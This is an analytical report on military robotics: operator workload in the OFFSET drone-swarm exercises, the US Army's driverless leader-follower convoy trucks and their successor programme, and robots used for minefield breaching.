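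Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. None were in the underload range. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, and neither commander reported having to stop. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, emphasizes how often workload crossed the overload threshold. That is consistent with these figures, since overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts but never lasted long.

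The number of robots doesn't explain when it occurred. The table gives the share of estimates in overload for five of the shifts.

| Shift in November 2021 | Robots available | Commander measured | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | First | 9.5% |
| 13 November, 14:30 | 74 real, 20 simulated | First | 2.2% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | Second | 7.7% |
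| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | Second | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | First, sharing command with the second | 0% |

The highest share came from a shift with only 26 simulated robots. This is probably both because the number of robots matters much less than what they need from the commander and because the measurements are noisy.

The commanders' accounts support the first explanation. Releasing a prepared plan took little effort, however many robots it launched, but choosing individual robots took a lot. At one point the first commander had to pick simulated drones out of a mixed group, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people nearby. The commander couldn't trust the dispatcher to tell them apart, so had to check each one and felt "red lined".

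On 16 November, important visitors came to watch, and the second commander launched everything at once. Many robots blocked each other over the launch area. The commander would normally have waited for them to clear on their own, but with the visitors watching, started issuing orders to clear them. Workload peaked a few minutes later, as the commander tried to work out which robots were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their jobs or been "killed" by simulated enemies. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range.

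The next day brought gusts of 28 miles an hour and repeated network failures. The longest overload came while the commander tried to issue orders through a system that kept failing. Later, older drones began falling out of the sky just after launch, while the commander had no position data and couldn't order the rest home. In another shift, positions on the display were at least 30 seconds old, and the first commander described the team as "flying blind". Both commanders also found it tiring to talk to colleagues outside the headset, especially one who switched rapidly between asking questions and giving new tasks.

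The second explanation, noisy measurement, is also plausible. The noise meter worked only part of the time, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress raises heart rate, so the software overestimated physical effort when a commander was anxious. The software was also trained on data from people supervising one simulated aircraft, a very different job.

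The largest gap is in the measurement of visual workload. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an existing model. A commander watching 90 icons therefore got the same visual score as one watching 26. Unnoticed problems wasted the most time in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, and a commander who overlooks a stranded robot may feel relaxed. Adams and colleagues measured workload, but not how many problems the commander missed or how long robots waited for help. Their results are good evidence that the job was bearable, but much weaker evidence that the commander knew what all the robots were doing.

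The 103 robots that the second commander used on 16 November include simulated ones and were counted over the whole two-hour shift. In the first 35 minutes, when all the robots were real, the commander deployed 74 different ones, many of them more than once. Their batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so they were not all in the air together. Northrop Grumman's team reported a larger demonstration at the same exercise, in which one user controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles.

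### When the swarm grows or shrinks

The number of working robots changed constantly during these shifts as batteries ran down, simulated enemies disabled robots and new groups took off. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes are tiring in themselves, in two online studies of 16 and 18 people recruited from the general public in Britain and the United States.

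Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished. They had to name its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, the clips showed four to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, they showed eight to 24, and the number could change by up to 16.

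After small changes in the number of drones, people were about as accurate as when the number stayed the same, but the previous clip affected how hard they rated the task. Ten drones felt no harder than usual if the previous clip had eight, and no easier than usual if it had 12. Hunt and colleagues conclude that small increases let people adjust gradually, while the effort of a demanding clip carries over to the next. With changes of eight drones, this pattern in the ratings largely disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

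Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental reset caused by surprise, and suggest that designers add robots gradually and remove them in large batches. The evidence for this advice is thin, because the samples are small and the paper reports no tests of statistical significance. Their third hypothesis was that larger jumps would shift workload ratings further from normal, but larger jumps produced smaller shifts. They still count the hypothesis as supported, partly because participants described big jumps as startling. A simpler explanation for the small-change results is that people may have started from the rating they gave seconds earlier and adjusted it too little.

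The study also tests only monitoring, and software can report a missing drone without human help. At Fort Campbell, commanders' workload rose mostly when they had to compose orders and work out what had gone wrong. An experiment that varied the swarm's size while people did those tasks would be more useful to an army.

### The people behind the commander

Northrop Grumman's team developed five roles over its field exercises. According to Taranta and colleagues, each role covers about as much work as one person could do without becoming overloaded.

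| Role | Work | People at the final exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets objectives, makes and changes the plan | 1 |
| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into tactics and directs the robots | 1 |
| Swarm health engineer | Watches the network and diagnoses faulty robots | 1 |
| Field operations officer | Runs launch, recovery, maintenance and safety | 1 |
| Field support | Deploys, recovers and prepares the robots | 8 or 9 |

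An engineer from the radio manufacturer also helped with the network, which brings the total to 13 or 14 people. The span of control was 174 robots to one commander, but the ratio of robots to people was only about 13 to 1. The team brought 274 robots to the exercise, 100 more than it used in that demonstration.

These roles take some of the hardest work away from the person who directs the swarm. This team's commander decided what the swarm should achieve but didn't give it orders, so the operator didn't have to plan the mission alone. The health engineer looked for failing robots. In tests by Porat and colleagues, each operator could monitor the health of only about 15 drones, so a swarm operator who also had to do the health engineer's job would probably direct far fewer than 174 robots.

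Raytheon's single commander had similar help. Colleagues acted as safety spotters, set up the dispatcher and changed batteries. Another team member told the commander which plans and tactics to use. Somebody had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to reactivate drones that simulated enemies had disabled, and the commander had to keep the drones on the ground until that person was clear.

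Some of this work would disappear outside an experiment. Taranta and colleagues expect better robots to need fewer support staff, and they attribute the operations officer's role partly to test safety. They also tried an automated trailer that stores and charges drones and moves them to and from two rooftop launch pads. With only two pads, the trailer suits a few drones flying in turn. Launching 100 drones at once would still require many trailers or people to lay the drones out.

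### From the training town to combat

The exercises showed that one well-trained person can launch, redirect and recover dozens of real robots in a crowded place, as long as most orders go to groups and other people look after the machines. This is a bigger achievement than doing the same in simulation, because the robots faced real wind, network failures and collisions. But the evidence comes from very few people, all experts. Raytheon's two commanders had spent four years on their system, and Northrop Grumman's operator was also an expert in its equipment. A soldier with a few weeks' training might trust the automation too much, or too little to let it work without interfering.

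Recognition was also unusually easy for the robots. The organisers put up 1,901 different printed tags designed for cameras to read, and the software looked up each tag's meaning in a table. Software that had to recognise actual objects would sometimes make errors, such as identifying a broom as a rifle. Adams and colleagues expect that such errors, or displays of the software's confidence, would add to the commander's workload. Live video might help the commander check what the software had identified, but in earlier exercises the team had found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and robots often lost contact.

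The enemy in these exercises was mostly a set of tags, some of them linked to Bluetooth devices that could disable a robot within range. This simulated enemy disabled many robots, which tested the commander's ability to cope with losses, but it couldn't study the swarm's habits, ambush the replacement drones or jam the network on purpose. The Raytheon system assumed that the commander had fast, reliable links to the robots, and workload rose sharply when those links failed by accident. *GURU* reports that a separate DARPA programme, CODE, tested groups of cooperating aircraft with communications switched off and without satellite navigation.

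Nobody had to make a lethal decision either. The robots' weapons were Bluetooth signals, and a mistake could lose points at most. Taranta and colleagues describe a function that could interrupt a robot's journey to engage a threat when the robot detects an immediate danger it can't escape. At best, a person would be on the loop for that action. If a person had to approve each attack, the approvals could take more time than all the other orders. For example, if 100 robots each found one possible target an hour, and a proper decision took two minutes, the decisions would take 200 minutes every hour, which is more than three people could handle even if they did nothing else.

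The longest shifts lasted about three and a half hours. On 16 November, the second commander's fatigue rating rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in two hours. After shifts of more than three hours, the same commander doubted they could stand much longer, though sitting down would have helped. The team worked long days for more than two weeks, so the commanders weren't fresh. But nobody directed a swarm through the night or took one over from an exhausted colleague in the middle of a fight. An army would need to know how long a new commander takes to understand what 100 robots are doing.

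Finally, the robots were cheap enough to lose. When the older drones fell from the sky on 17 November, the team recalled the others and carried on with the rovers. A navy with swarm boats or an army with trucks full of fuel would tolerate far fewer losses. Its operators would have to check each vehicle sooner and step in more often, so each operator could supervise fewer vehicles.

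## The US Army's driverless convoy trucks

The US Army began automating its supply trucks to protect the people inside them. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan attacked convoys with roadside bombs, and according to Axios' *The Army steps up its pace on self-driving cars* (2019), more than half of all battlefield casualties occurred during deliveries of fuel, food and other supplies. Axios doesn't say which wars or years it counted, so the figure is only a rough guide. In April 2019, the Army dedicated its new convoy trucks at Fort Bliss, Texas, to 16 fallen truck drivers, according to DefenseScoop.

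*What is The Correct Level of Autonomy?* (2015), a set of slides from a National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) panel, includes the case for automation made by Joseph Bell, an Army contractor. Bell argued that adding armour had stopped helping, since the trucks already carried as much as they could without losing cargo space or mobility. The United States was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on better armour, while its enemies spent hundreds of dollars on better explosives. Truck companies also moved less cargo than they once had, because they needed soldiers for the gun trucks that escorted each convoy.

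According to *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* (Tadjdeh, 2022), the Army began working on autonomous vehicles in 1999 and has used test platforms including Humvees, mine-resistant vehicles and several kinds of truck. One of the earlier projects, the Autonomous Mobility Applique System (AMAS), demonstrated uncrewed trucks following a crewed one. American Security Today says the later Expedient Leader-Follower programme built on that work.

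### How the followers keep to the path

The Army used the Palletized Load System (PLS), a ten-wheeled truck that carries pallets and containers. Each truck needs two kits. The by-wire kit lets a computer control the steering, brakes and accelerator. The autonomy kit contains the sensors and software that determine where the truck should go. Robotic Research, which made the autonomy kit, said in a 2017 briefing to NDIA that a standard connection between the two would let the same autonomy kit drive different types of truck. A soldier in the lead vehicle controls the followers through a screen (*Army Rolling Ahead With Manned-Unmanned Convoys*, 2018).

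Major Benjamin Hormann, a project officer, told Military Times that the lead truck drops electronic "breadcrumbs" for the followers to pick up. These mark points along the leader's path, and each follower steers along them while adjusting its speed to keep its place in the column. The AMAS followers had several ways of tracking the leader, so losing one method didn't have to stop the convoy. Bell's slides also listed a requirement that the trucks work without satellite navigation.

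The slides set out what the Army wanted in 2015:

| Requirement | Figure |
|---|---|
| Followers per lead truck | 3 to 7 |
| Distance from the leader's path | Within 9 inches (23 cm) |
| Gap between trucks | 10 to 150 metres, fixed or variable |
| Speed | 3 to 55 mph |
| Average distance between failures that stop the system | At least 15,000 miles |
| Share of time available for use | At least 90% |
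| Average repair time in the field | 20 minutes |
| Extra routine checks per truck | No more than 10 minutes |

The nine inches are measured from the leader's path, not from the path of the truck in front. If each truck copied the one ahead and drifted nine inches in the same direction, the seventh follower would be 1.6 metres off the path. An error that large could destroy the truck on a narrow road or near buried bombs.

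At 55 mph, a truck covers the shortest gap, ten metres, in 0.4 seconds, less time than most drivers need to react, so the software has to start braking by itself. At the longest gap, 150 metres, a leader and seven followers stretch over more than a kilometre, so the soldiers in front can't see what is happening at the back and have to rely on the screen.

When something blocks the path, a follower should go around it and then restore its distance from the vehicle ahead. Robotic Research listed "negative obstacles", such as holes and ditches, as especially difficult at high speed. A truck's sensor can detect a rock from far away, but a ditch often appears only as a strip of missing ground. Following reduces this danger because the leader has already driven over the same ground. However, a follower that swerves around a broken-down car leaves the tested path and has to rely on its own sensors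 to assess the ground.

If a follower loses contact with the leader, it should make a safe, controlled stop. Robotic Research also worked on "safe harbor" functions, which determine what a truck does if someone attacks the convoy or the sensors fail. A soldier can then take over by driving the truck from its cab or by remote control. *Autonomous Vehicles Showcase U.S. Army Innovation at Native Fury 2024* (Black, 2024) describes a later version of the truck with coloured lights that show its state to people nearby. Blue means a person is driving. Steady amber means the truck is waiting for a robotic command, and flashing amber means it is carrying one out.

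### What happens when a bomb goes off

Bell's slides work through an attack on a convoy of nine cargo trucks, six gun trucks and one command vehicle. The cargo trucks travel in three groups, each with a crewed leader and two empty followers. A bomb explodes in front of the first follower in one of the groups, and the convoy responds as follows:

1. The explosion disables the first follower. The second loses its signal, stops and waits for orders.
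2. The crewed vehicles beyond the blast drive out of the danger area. Those behind it stop, and the gun trucks form a defensive perimeter.
3. Every crewed vehicle reports in. The commander learns that the damaged truck was empty, so nobody has to be rescued and the soldiers can concentrate on defence.
4. Once the area is secure, the commander reassigns the undamaged follower to the next group.
5. Soldiers get out, attach a tow bar to the damaged truck and get back in. The last follower tows it away.

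The empty cab may have saved two lives in step 1, but in step 5 soldiers are on foot beside a road where a bomb has just exploded. They would also have to go out on foot for a truck that had broken down, unless the commander was willing to abandon it and its cargo.

The convoy carries 27 people, three in each gun truck and the command vehicle and two in each lead truck. With two soldiers in every cargo truck, it would carry 39. Automation therefore removes 12 people, or 31%, and 21 of the remaining 27 are in the gun trucks and command vehicle. Bell planned for the followers' crews to man gun trucks and do other jobs rather than stay at the base, and 12 soldiers are enough to crew four of the six gun trucks.

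### Expedient Leader-Follower at Fort Bliss and Fort Polk

The Army launched Expedient Leader-Follower in 2017 and awarded the main contracts the next year. Daigle (2018) reports in *Autonomous technology headed to the battlefield thanks to U.S. Army, Oshkosh deal* that Oshkosh Defense, the maker of the PLS, received $49 million to fit existing trucks with autonomous technology. Robotic Research received $49.7 million over three years for its autonomy kits.

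The Army originally planned to put 300 autonomous trucks into service in 2025. According to Axios, Army Secretary Mark Esper was impressed by a demonstration and asked for a faster schedule, so the Army cut its list of requirements from 45 to 15. That cut may have removed some of the 2015 figures. The Army showed the first ten trucks at Fort Bliss in April 2019 and planned to send 60 more to two other bases.

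Most of the testing with soldiers took place at Fort Polk, Louisiana. By April 2021 the 41st Transportation Company there had 60 systems, enough for every PLS in the company (Wakefield, 2021, *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability*). Each month the soldiers went on a training mission of three to five days and told the developers what needed changing. For instance, they asked for grid lines on the remote-driving cameras and got them 90 days later. Engineers tested new software at Camp Grayling, Michigan, before soldiers received it. *New Autonomous Technologies at Camp Grayling Greatly Reduce Risks* (Thomas, 2021) describes one such test, meant to catch bugs and make sure the trucks would go into robotic mode.

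Later updates automated some of the work at each end of a journey. On a soldier's order, the trucks could form a column by themselves and later park in a line, nose to tail or side by side. Another update let a convoy with trailers reverse without a soldier getting out to insert a locking pin in each trailer. Small changes like these affect how many people a convoy needs, because a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do such jobs.

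According to Military Times, the company's trucks had driven at least 2,000 "unmanned" miles by 2021. Soldiers rode in the trucks but did not drive them. Tadjdeh reports that robotics testing with several vehicle types covered more than 3,000 further miles at an exercise in Arizona that autumn.

These distances are too short to establish whether the system met the 2015 reliability requirement. If failures occur at random, testers would need to drive about 45,000 miles without one to be 95% confident that the average distance between failures is at least 15,000 miles. The tests were useful for finding faults and learning what soldiers wanted, but not for estimating how often an empty truck would strand a convoy.

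### How many trucks actually followed

Accounts of the programme give very different numbers of followers, partly because they mix plans with practice.

| Year | Followers per lead truck | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 to 7 | Requirement |
| 2018 | Up to 9 | Plan for the 2020 demonstration |
| 2019 | About 6 | Plan described at Fort Bliss |
| 2021 | 9 | "Typically" run at Fort Polk, according to Military Times |
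| 2021 | 4 | Used in training at Fort Polk, according to Johnson and colleagues |
| 2024 | 1 to 3 | Function used in an exercise in Saudi Arabia |
| 2024 | 4 | Goal for the successor programme |

The two figures for Fort Polk can't both describe normal practice. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) gives four as the limit of the technology at the time and nine as a goal for the 2030s. Its account is more reliable because Captain Johnson commanded the 41st Transportation Company and Overton was the Army's lead developer of requirements for these trucks. Jim Frelk, Robotic Research's senior vice president, told Tadjdeh that an autonomous convoy typically had seven or eight vehicles, but he wasn't speaking only of Fort Polk.

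Having four followers also fits how the Army organizes its trucks. A PLS company has 60 trucks in squads of ten, so a leader with four followers moves half a squad, and a leader with nine moves all of it.

### The people needed for ten trucks

An ordinary PLS has a crew of two, a driver and a truck commander. How much a squad of ten trucks can reduce its crew depends heavily on whether anyone rides in the follower trucks.

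| How the ten trucks travel | Drivers at the wheel | Soldiers aboard |
|---|---|---|
| A full crew in every truck | 10 | 20 |
| Two lead trucks, each with four empty followers | 2 | 4 |
| One lead truck with nine empty followers | 1 | 2 |
| Two lead trucks, each with four followers and one rider per follower | 2 | 12 |
| One lead truck with nine followers and one rider per follower | 1 | 11 |

Splitting a ten-truck convoy into two groups, each with a crewed leader and four driverless followers, cuts the number of soldiers needed from 20 to 4. Using one leader with nine followers cuts it by only two more. If each follower carries a rider, more than half of the original 20 soldiers are still in the convoy and exposed to bombs, although the riders are free to watch for an ambush and shoot back.

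The kits also need maintenance. The extra checks allowed in 2015, at ten minutes per truck, would add 100 minutes of work before a squad of ten trucks could leave. If each kit is available exactly 90% of the time and the kits fail independently, all ten will be working only about 35% of the time. On average, one truck in ten would have to be driven by hand or left behind, so the squad needs a spare crew.

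At Fort Polk, a field team also collected data, while government and company engineers updated the software. Some of them were there only for the experiment, but an ordinary transport company would still need someone who could repair sensors and radios, which a truck mechanic may not know how to do.

The Army wanted driverless trucks so that it could expose fewer soldiers to danger at a time and move more cargo with the rest. Johnson and colleagues write that the technology isn't meant to reduce the number of soldiers in truck companies. Drivers need to sleep after a convoy run, which can take up to 17 hours, but the trucks can keep running.

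Suppose a squad has 20 soldiers and ten cargo trucks. If every truck has a crew of two, all 20 soldiers are on the road, the trucks stand idle while the soldiers sleep, and the escort has to come from another unit. With two crewed lead trucks and eight driverless followers, four soldiers can run the cargo trucks and six can man two gun trucks. The other ten can sleep, then take the next run. The same 20 soldiers can then provide their own escort and keep the trucks moving day and night, as long as they can also load, refuel and repair them fast enough.

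### Why nine followers aren't nine separate vehicles

The lead driver controls all nine followers by driving one truck, much as one order directed a whole group of robots in OFFSET. Calling this a span of control of nine would be misleading, because at a fork in the road the driver makes one choice for all ten trucks. A follower that is working properly needs no separate interaction, so the fan-out formula puts almost no limit on the number of followers.

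The limit arises because a follower that stalls holds up the trucks behind it, and those in front usually have to wait too. McKay, a researcher on a study of army convoys by the research organisation RAND, says in Power Systems Design's *Autonomous Vehicle Tech may Improve US Army Convoy Safety* that the whole convoy becomes vulnerable if one truck halts at an obstacle its software can't handle.

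Suppose each follower needs help once every 200 miles and each halt lasts ten minutes. On a 200-mile trip, a convoy with nine followers will stop nine times on average. Ten trucks waiting for 90 minutes lose 15 truck-hours. If the same ten trucks travel as two separate convoys with four followers each, they stop eight times in total, but each halt holds up only five trucks, so the loss is 6.7 truck-hours. Splitting the convoy requires only two more soldiers.

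A convoy of nine followers therefore needs much more reliable trucks than a convoy of four, even though the lead driver's work is nearly the same when nothing goes wrong. This may be one reason the Army put off the larger convoy until the 2030s.

### Whether the lead truck needs a driver

The contractors, Oshkosh and Robotic Research, told the news site Breaking Defense in 2018 that they could take the humans out of the convoy altogether if the Army wanted (*Army Wants 70 Self-Driving Supply Trucks By 2020*). The Army wanted a soldier driving the lead truck, at least at first. According to the same article, it planned a completely uncrewed convoy for a later phase, perhaps as early as 2022.

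The contractors had some basis for their claim. Besides following a leader, trucks with these kits could drive to a series of points that a soldier had marked on a map. But they couldn't necessarily tell whether the route was still a good one. According to Axios, this is harder in a war than in a city because war zones lack detailed digital maps, roads become impassable from one day to the next, and road signs are often damaged or misleading.

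The followers at Fort Polk weren't designed to make such judgments. According to Military Times, they wouldn't stop at a stop sign or make a left turn unless the leader did. Bell's slides limited leader-follower to combat areas without civilian traffic nearby. Johnson and colleagues claim that trucks following a crewed leader had already shown they could drive on any surface and in any conditions as if each had a full crew.

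Besides steering, the soldiers in the lead truck can notice that a village is strangely empty, talk to a police officer at a roadblock or walk back to a stalled truck. Replacing the other nine crews in a ten-truck squad saves 18 soldiers, while replacing the lead crew as well saves two more and leaves nobody in the cargo trucks to do these things. The contractors were also selling the equipment, and the driving at Fort Polk and in Arizona did not test a convoy without a lead driver in combat conditions.

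RAND was more cautious than the Army. It compared three arrangements, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army could save lives with machine autonomy and unmanned ground vehicle (UGV)* (2020): a fully autonomous convoy, a "partially unmanned" one with a crewed leader and empty followers, and a "minimally manned" one. In a minimally manned convoy, a driver stays in each follower and takes over when the software can't handle a situation, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review.

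RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) recommends the minimally manned convoy as a necessary step towards the partially unmanned one. McKay considered the minimally manned convoy ready for use on highways and in cities, but expected empty followers on highways to take several more years. RAND also warned about cyberattacks, and warned that the trucks' potential to save lives could create pressure to use them before the Army had solved their problems.

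RAND's proposal would give up most of the benefit of driverless trucks, because a ten-truck squad would still have 11 soldiers in it and the drivers in the followers would still need rest. Those drivers would also spend hours watching a system that rarely requires intervention, and people in the laboratory tests stopped noticing problems under those conditions. But a driver already in the cab can restart a stalled truck in seconds, without anyone having to walk along the road.

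### Why the Army closed the programme

In early 2022, Frelk said the basic software needed little more work before the Army could deploy it. He also said the sensors needed hardening and the equipment needed to be better integrated with the trucks. The Army was planning more work on reliability.

About a year later, the Army began winding the programme down, and the technology would not go into production in its existing form. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the Army had awarded Oshkosh and Robotic Research contracts to close Expedient Leader-Follower and turn the vehicles back into ordinary trucks. Robotic Research told the site that it had received $53.1 million for 60 months of work.

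The Army presented this as a change in how it buys technology. It had paid for and managed the development of its own system, but would now choose among systems that companies had already developed. Kent Shea, an Army product manager, said this would let the service modernise at the pace of industry. Kevin O'Brien of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, pointed to two decades of rapid progress by private companies, some of which were now developing civilian driverless trucks.

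This explanation is plausible, since private investment had become very large. Robotic Research alone raised $228 million in late 2021, more than four times what it received from the Army for leader-follower. Unfinished work on reliability could also have contributed to the decision. The public record of the tests consists mostly of miles driven and soldiers' impressions. It has no count of how often trucks stopped or people had to take over, so outsiders can't tell how far the system was from being ready.

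### The move to commercial kits

The new programme is called the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). DIU ran a competition called the Ground Expeditionary Autonomy Retrofit System (GEARS) to find suppliers. It wanted kits that would let a PLS drive in a convoy, follow points on a map, and be driven by remote control. Competitors had to be able to convert up to six trucks within a year and 50 or more within 30 months.

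In December 2023 the Army chose Robotic Research, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics to share $14.8 million and build four prototypes each, according to *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023). Up to two of the companies would go on to formal tests with six trucks each. The winner would then build 35 more, making 41 for the first Army unit.

Under the new approach, one soldier would lead four uncrewed trucks, the same number as at Fort Polk, according to a February 2024 presentation by project manager Kyle Bruner. The lead truck would carry one soldier instead of two, so a squad of ten trucks would need two soldiers rather than four. The Army still aimed for full autonomy in the long term and planned to approach it in steps.

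Soldiers also tried autonomous trucks abroad. Moore (2023) reports in *1st TSC demonstrates autonomous vehicles in Kuwait* that three PLS trucks drove a short off-road course there in July 2023, and nobody gave driving inputs to the trailing vehicles. In May 2024, according to Black, soldiers took autonomous trucks onto Saudi highways in a convoy with US Marines. The convoy commander said the trucks could make the journey robotically, but the system "enhances but does not replace" the driver. Black doesn't say whether anyone was in the following trucks, so the exercise is weak evidence that empty trucks are ready for highways.

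By early 2025 the Army had narrowed the competition to Carnegie Robotics and Forterra, formerly Robotic Research. In Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025), Major General Michelle Donahue forecast that the trucks would let a truck company move 50% more cargo. She also warned that fielding could take 24 months instead of 12 to 18, because Congress hadn't passed a defence budget and the Army might lack money for tests.

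The schedule has moved several times. In February 2024 Bruner was aiming for fiscal year 2026. By February 2026 the Army expected the first prototypes to reach soldiers in early fiscal 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*. A few months later the Army chose Carnegie Robotics and brought the date forward to the middle of fiscal 2027, or about spring 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Forterra, which had supplied the autonomy kits for the original programme, lost the competition.

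In June 2026 the Army asked only Carnegie Robotics to submit a proposal for a ten-year production contract, according to SamSearch's *AUTONOMOUS TRANSPORT VEHICLE SYSTEM (ATV-S)* (2026). The Army has also been buying trucks to put the kits on. According to Army Recognition's *US Army Orders Autonomous Oshkosh PLS A2 Trucks to Secure Frontline Convoys*, Oshkosh announced an $89 million order for new PLS trucks and related equipment in October 2025 and described the model as "autonomy-ready", though such a truck still needs a driver until someone installs a working kit.

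Other manufacturers hope for similar orders. At an Army trade show in October 2026, several companies displayed uncrewed versions of existing vehicles, although Shephard Media's *AUSA 2026* (2026) notes that there were few concrete opportunities to sell them. The Army had planned to start increasing production of driverless convoy trucks in 2021. As of late 2026, it has chosen a supplier but is still waiting for the prototypes that will equip its first unit.

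## Ground robots for minefields and front-line supply

Driverless convoy trucks depend on the soldiers in front, who choose the route and drive over it first. Close to the enemy, armies would rather send a robot first, mainly to open lanes through minefields and to carry supplies over the last few kilometres to the front. These robots often cross ground that nobody has checked, while an enemy watches and shoots.

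### A breach, step by step

Breaching an obstacle means forcing a lane through it, usually under fire. The obstacle is typically a belt of mines, barbed wire and an anti-tank ditch. A breach only has to open a strip wide enough for vehicles, whereas engineers who clear a minefield after a war try to find every mine.

The US Army's usual method for clearing a path through a minefield relies on technology from the 1950s. An armoured vehicle tows a launcher up to the minefield and fires a line of explosives across it, which sets off the mines in its path. Sometimes soldiers also have to run forward, throw a grappling hook over the wire and drag the wire away. According to Military Times' *How the Army plans to remove soldiers from the deadly breach* (2024), units start five lanes for each one they need, so a division that needs three lanes has to attempt 15.

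In April 2018, American and British soldiers at Grafenwoehr in Germany tried to do the most dangerous parts by remote control. The Army called the project the Robotic Complex Breach Concept. A more elaborate trial followed in May 2019 at Yakima, Washington. Defense News (2019) watched that one, which went roughly as follows:

1. **Scout.** A small drone looked over the obstacles, and a quadcopter checked the air for chemical weapons.
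2. **Hide.** A robotic buggy laid a smoke screen that lasted about 30 minutes.
3. **Suppress.** Two robotic vehicles with machine guns fired at the defenders to keep their heads down.
4. **Clear.** An Assault Breacher Vehicle, a tank chassis with a mine plough and line charges, cleared a path through the mines. It planted stakes as it advanced to mark the safe lane.
5. **Fill.** A second Assault Breacher Vehicle drove up the lane and pushed earth into the ditch with its blade.
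6. **Assault.** The attacking force moved through the gap.

General Mike Murray, who ran the Army's modernisation command, said no soldiers were in the vehicles that made the initial breach, according to DSIAC's *Army Tests Robot-Force Attack on Enemy “Tank Ditch, Minefield”*. But soldiers controlled the robots from other vehicles nearby.

| Trial | Robot | Job | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
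| 2018 | M58 Wolf | Laid smoke | One soldier in another armoured vehicle |
| 2018 | Terrier | Bulldozed mines and filled the ditch | One soldier in the back of a Bradley fighting vehicle |
| 2019 | Humvee with a machine gun | Fired at the defenders | Soldiers in a second Humvee |
| 2019 | M113 carrier with a machine gun | Fired at the defenders | One operator in a Stryker armoured vehicle |
| 2019 | Two Assault Breacher Vehicles | Cleared the lane and filled the ditch | Marines in one command vehicle |

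Operators drove the robots entirely by remote control in 2018, and an armed robot would have needed a second person to aim and fire, according to Breaking Defense's *US, UK Test Robot Breachers, Drones In Germany* (2018). In 2019 the soldiers used Xbox controllers, and most felt proficient within a few days. Their officers considered giving the robots more autonomy but kept the operators in the loop. The two breachers shared one command vehicle, but several Marines could sit inside it, so one person did not necessarily drive both.

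The first run at Yakima took two and a half hours and the second took two. Captain Nichole Rotte, whose company carried out the breach, considered this about as fast as a crewed breach. The robots made the job safer but didn't make it quicker or clearly reduce the number of people involved. The tests were also easier than combat. At Grafenwoehr the mines were inert, the range authorities didn't allow a live line charge, and nobody tried to jam the radios.

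### How far back the operators could go

At Grafenwoehr, the control vehicle needed a clear line of sight to the robot, so the soldiers operating it could be only 500 to 800 metres away, as project officer Andy Kahmann explains in Manganaro (2019), *Taking Soldiers out of the point of breach*. A soldier at that distance is still within range of enemy direct fire. The smoke vehicle got up to a kilometre away without losing contact.

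For Yakima, engineers planned to relay the signal through a radio on a tethered drone flying above the control vehicle. The vehicle could then stay behind a hill while the drone kept the robot in view.

A robot that breaks down can also block the lane. "You only have one lane," Murray said of an 80-ton vehicle breaking down in the ditch. Nothing else at the site could push it aside, so the force would have to start again elsewhere. Soldiers may be able to tow away a stalled convoy truck, but in a breach they would have to do this in a minefield under fire. As a fallback, soldiers in Rotte's unit drove up in a Stryker and took over the robot by hand, which would expose people to the danger the robots were meant to keep them away from.

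Murray and Rotte therefore became interested in vehicles the Army could afford to abandon. Murray suggested converting some of its thousands of old M113 carriers. The Army still funded the heavy option, hiring Cybernet in May 2022 to build a remote-control kit for the Assault Breacher Vehicle, according to Army Times' *US Army digs deeper to develop robotic breachers* (2022). But much of the later experimentation has used smaller, cheaper machines.

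### Breaching with small drones

In April 2026 a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried this cheaper kind of breach against a simulated enemy at Fort Polk, according to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026). First, a large drone carrying two small ones stood in for a weapon against the enemy's jammers. Small drones then flew in five waves of five, some to attack bunkers and vehicles and others to drop smoke. Finally, two ground robots carried 28-pound (13 kg) explosive charges up to the mined wire, soldiers detonated the charges remotely, and the infantry went in.

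Each drone had its own operator, so every wave needed at least five. In a separate exercise during the same training period, the brigade gave one soldier three drones. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said this "didn't work that well". By June, one of his companies was flying three to five drones per operator with fewer problems. Bell wants one soldier to control 15 to 30.

Bell's goal may be harder than it looks next to the OFFSET exercises, where the swarms had expert commanders and robots that chose their own paths. Bell's soldiers built their own drones for about $750 each, not including software to guide the final approach. Without that software, a drone probably needs a pilot's full attention just as it reaches a target.

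The ground robots worked, but Bell wants sturdier ones that don't get stuck. Better navigation software may not solve this. Soldiers of the 36th Engineer Brigade give their robotic vehicles a point on the map and let them drive there, then take over with a controller if the ground becomes narrow or difficult (*U.S. Army's Innovating warfighting*). The software can drive the approach, but a breach lane is both narrow and difficult, so the operator probably has to steer through it.

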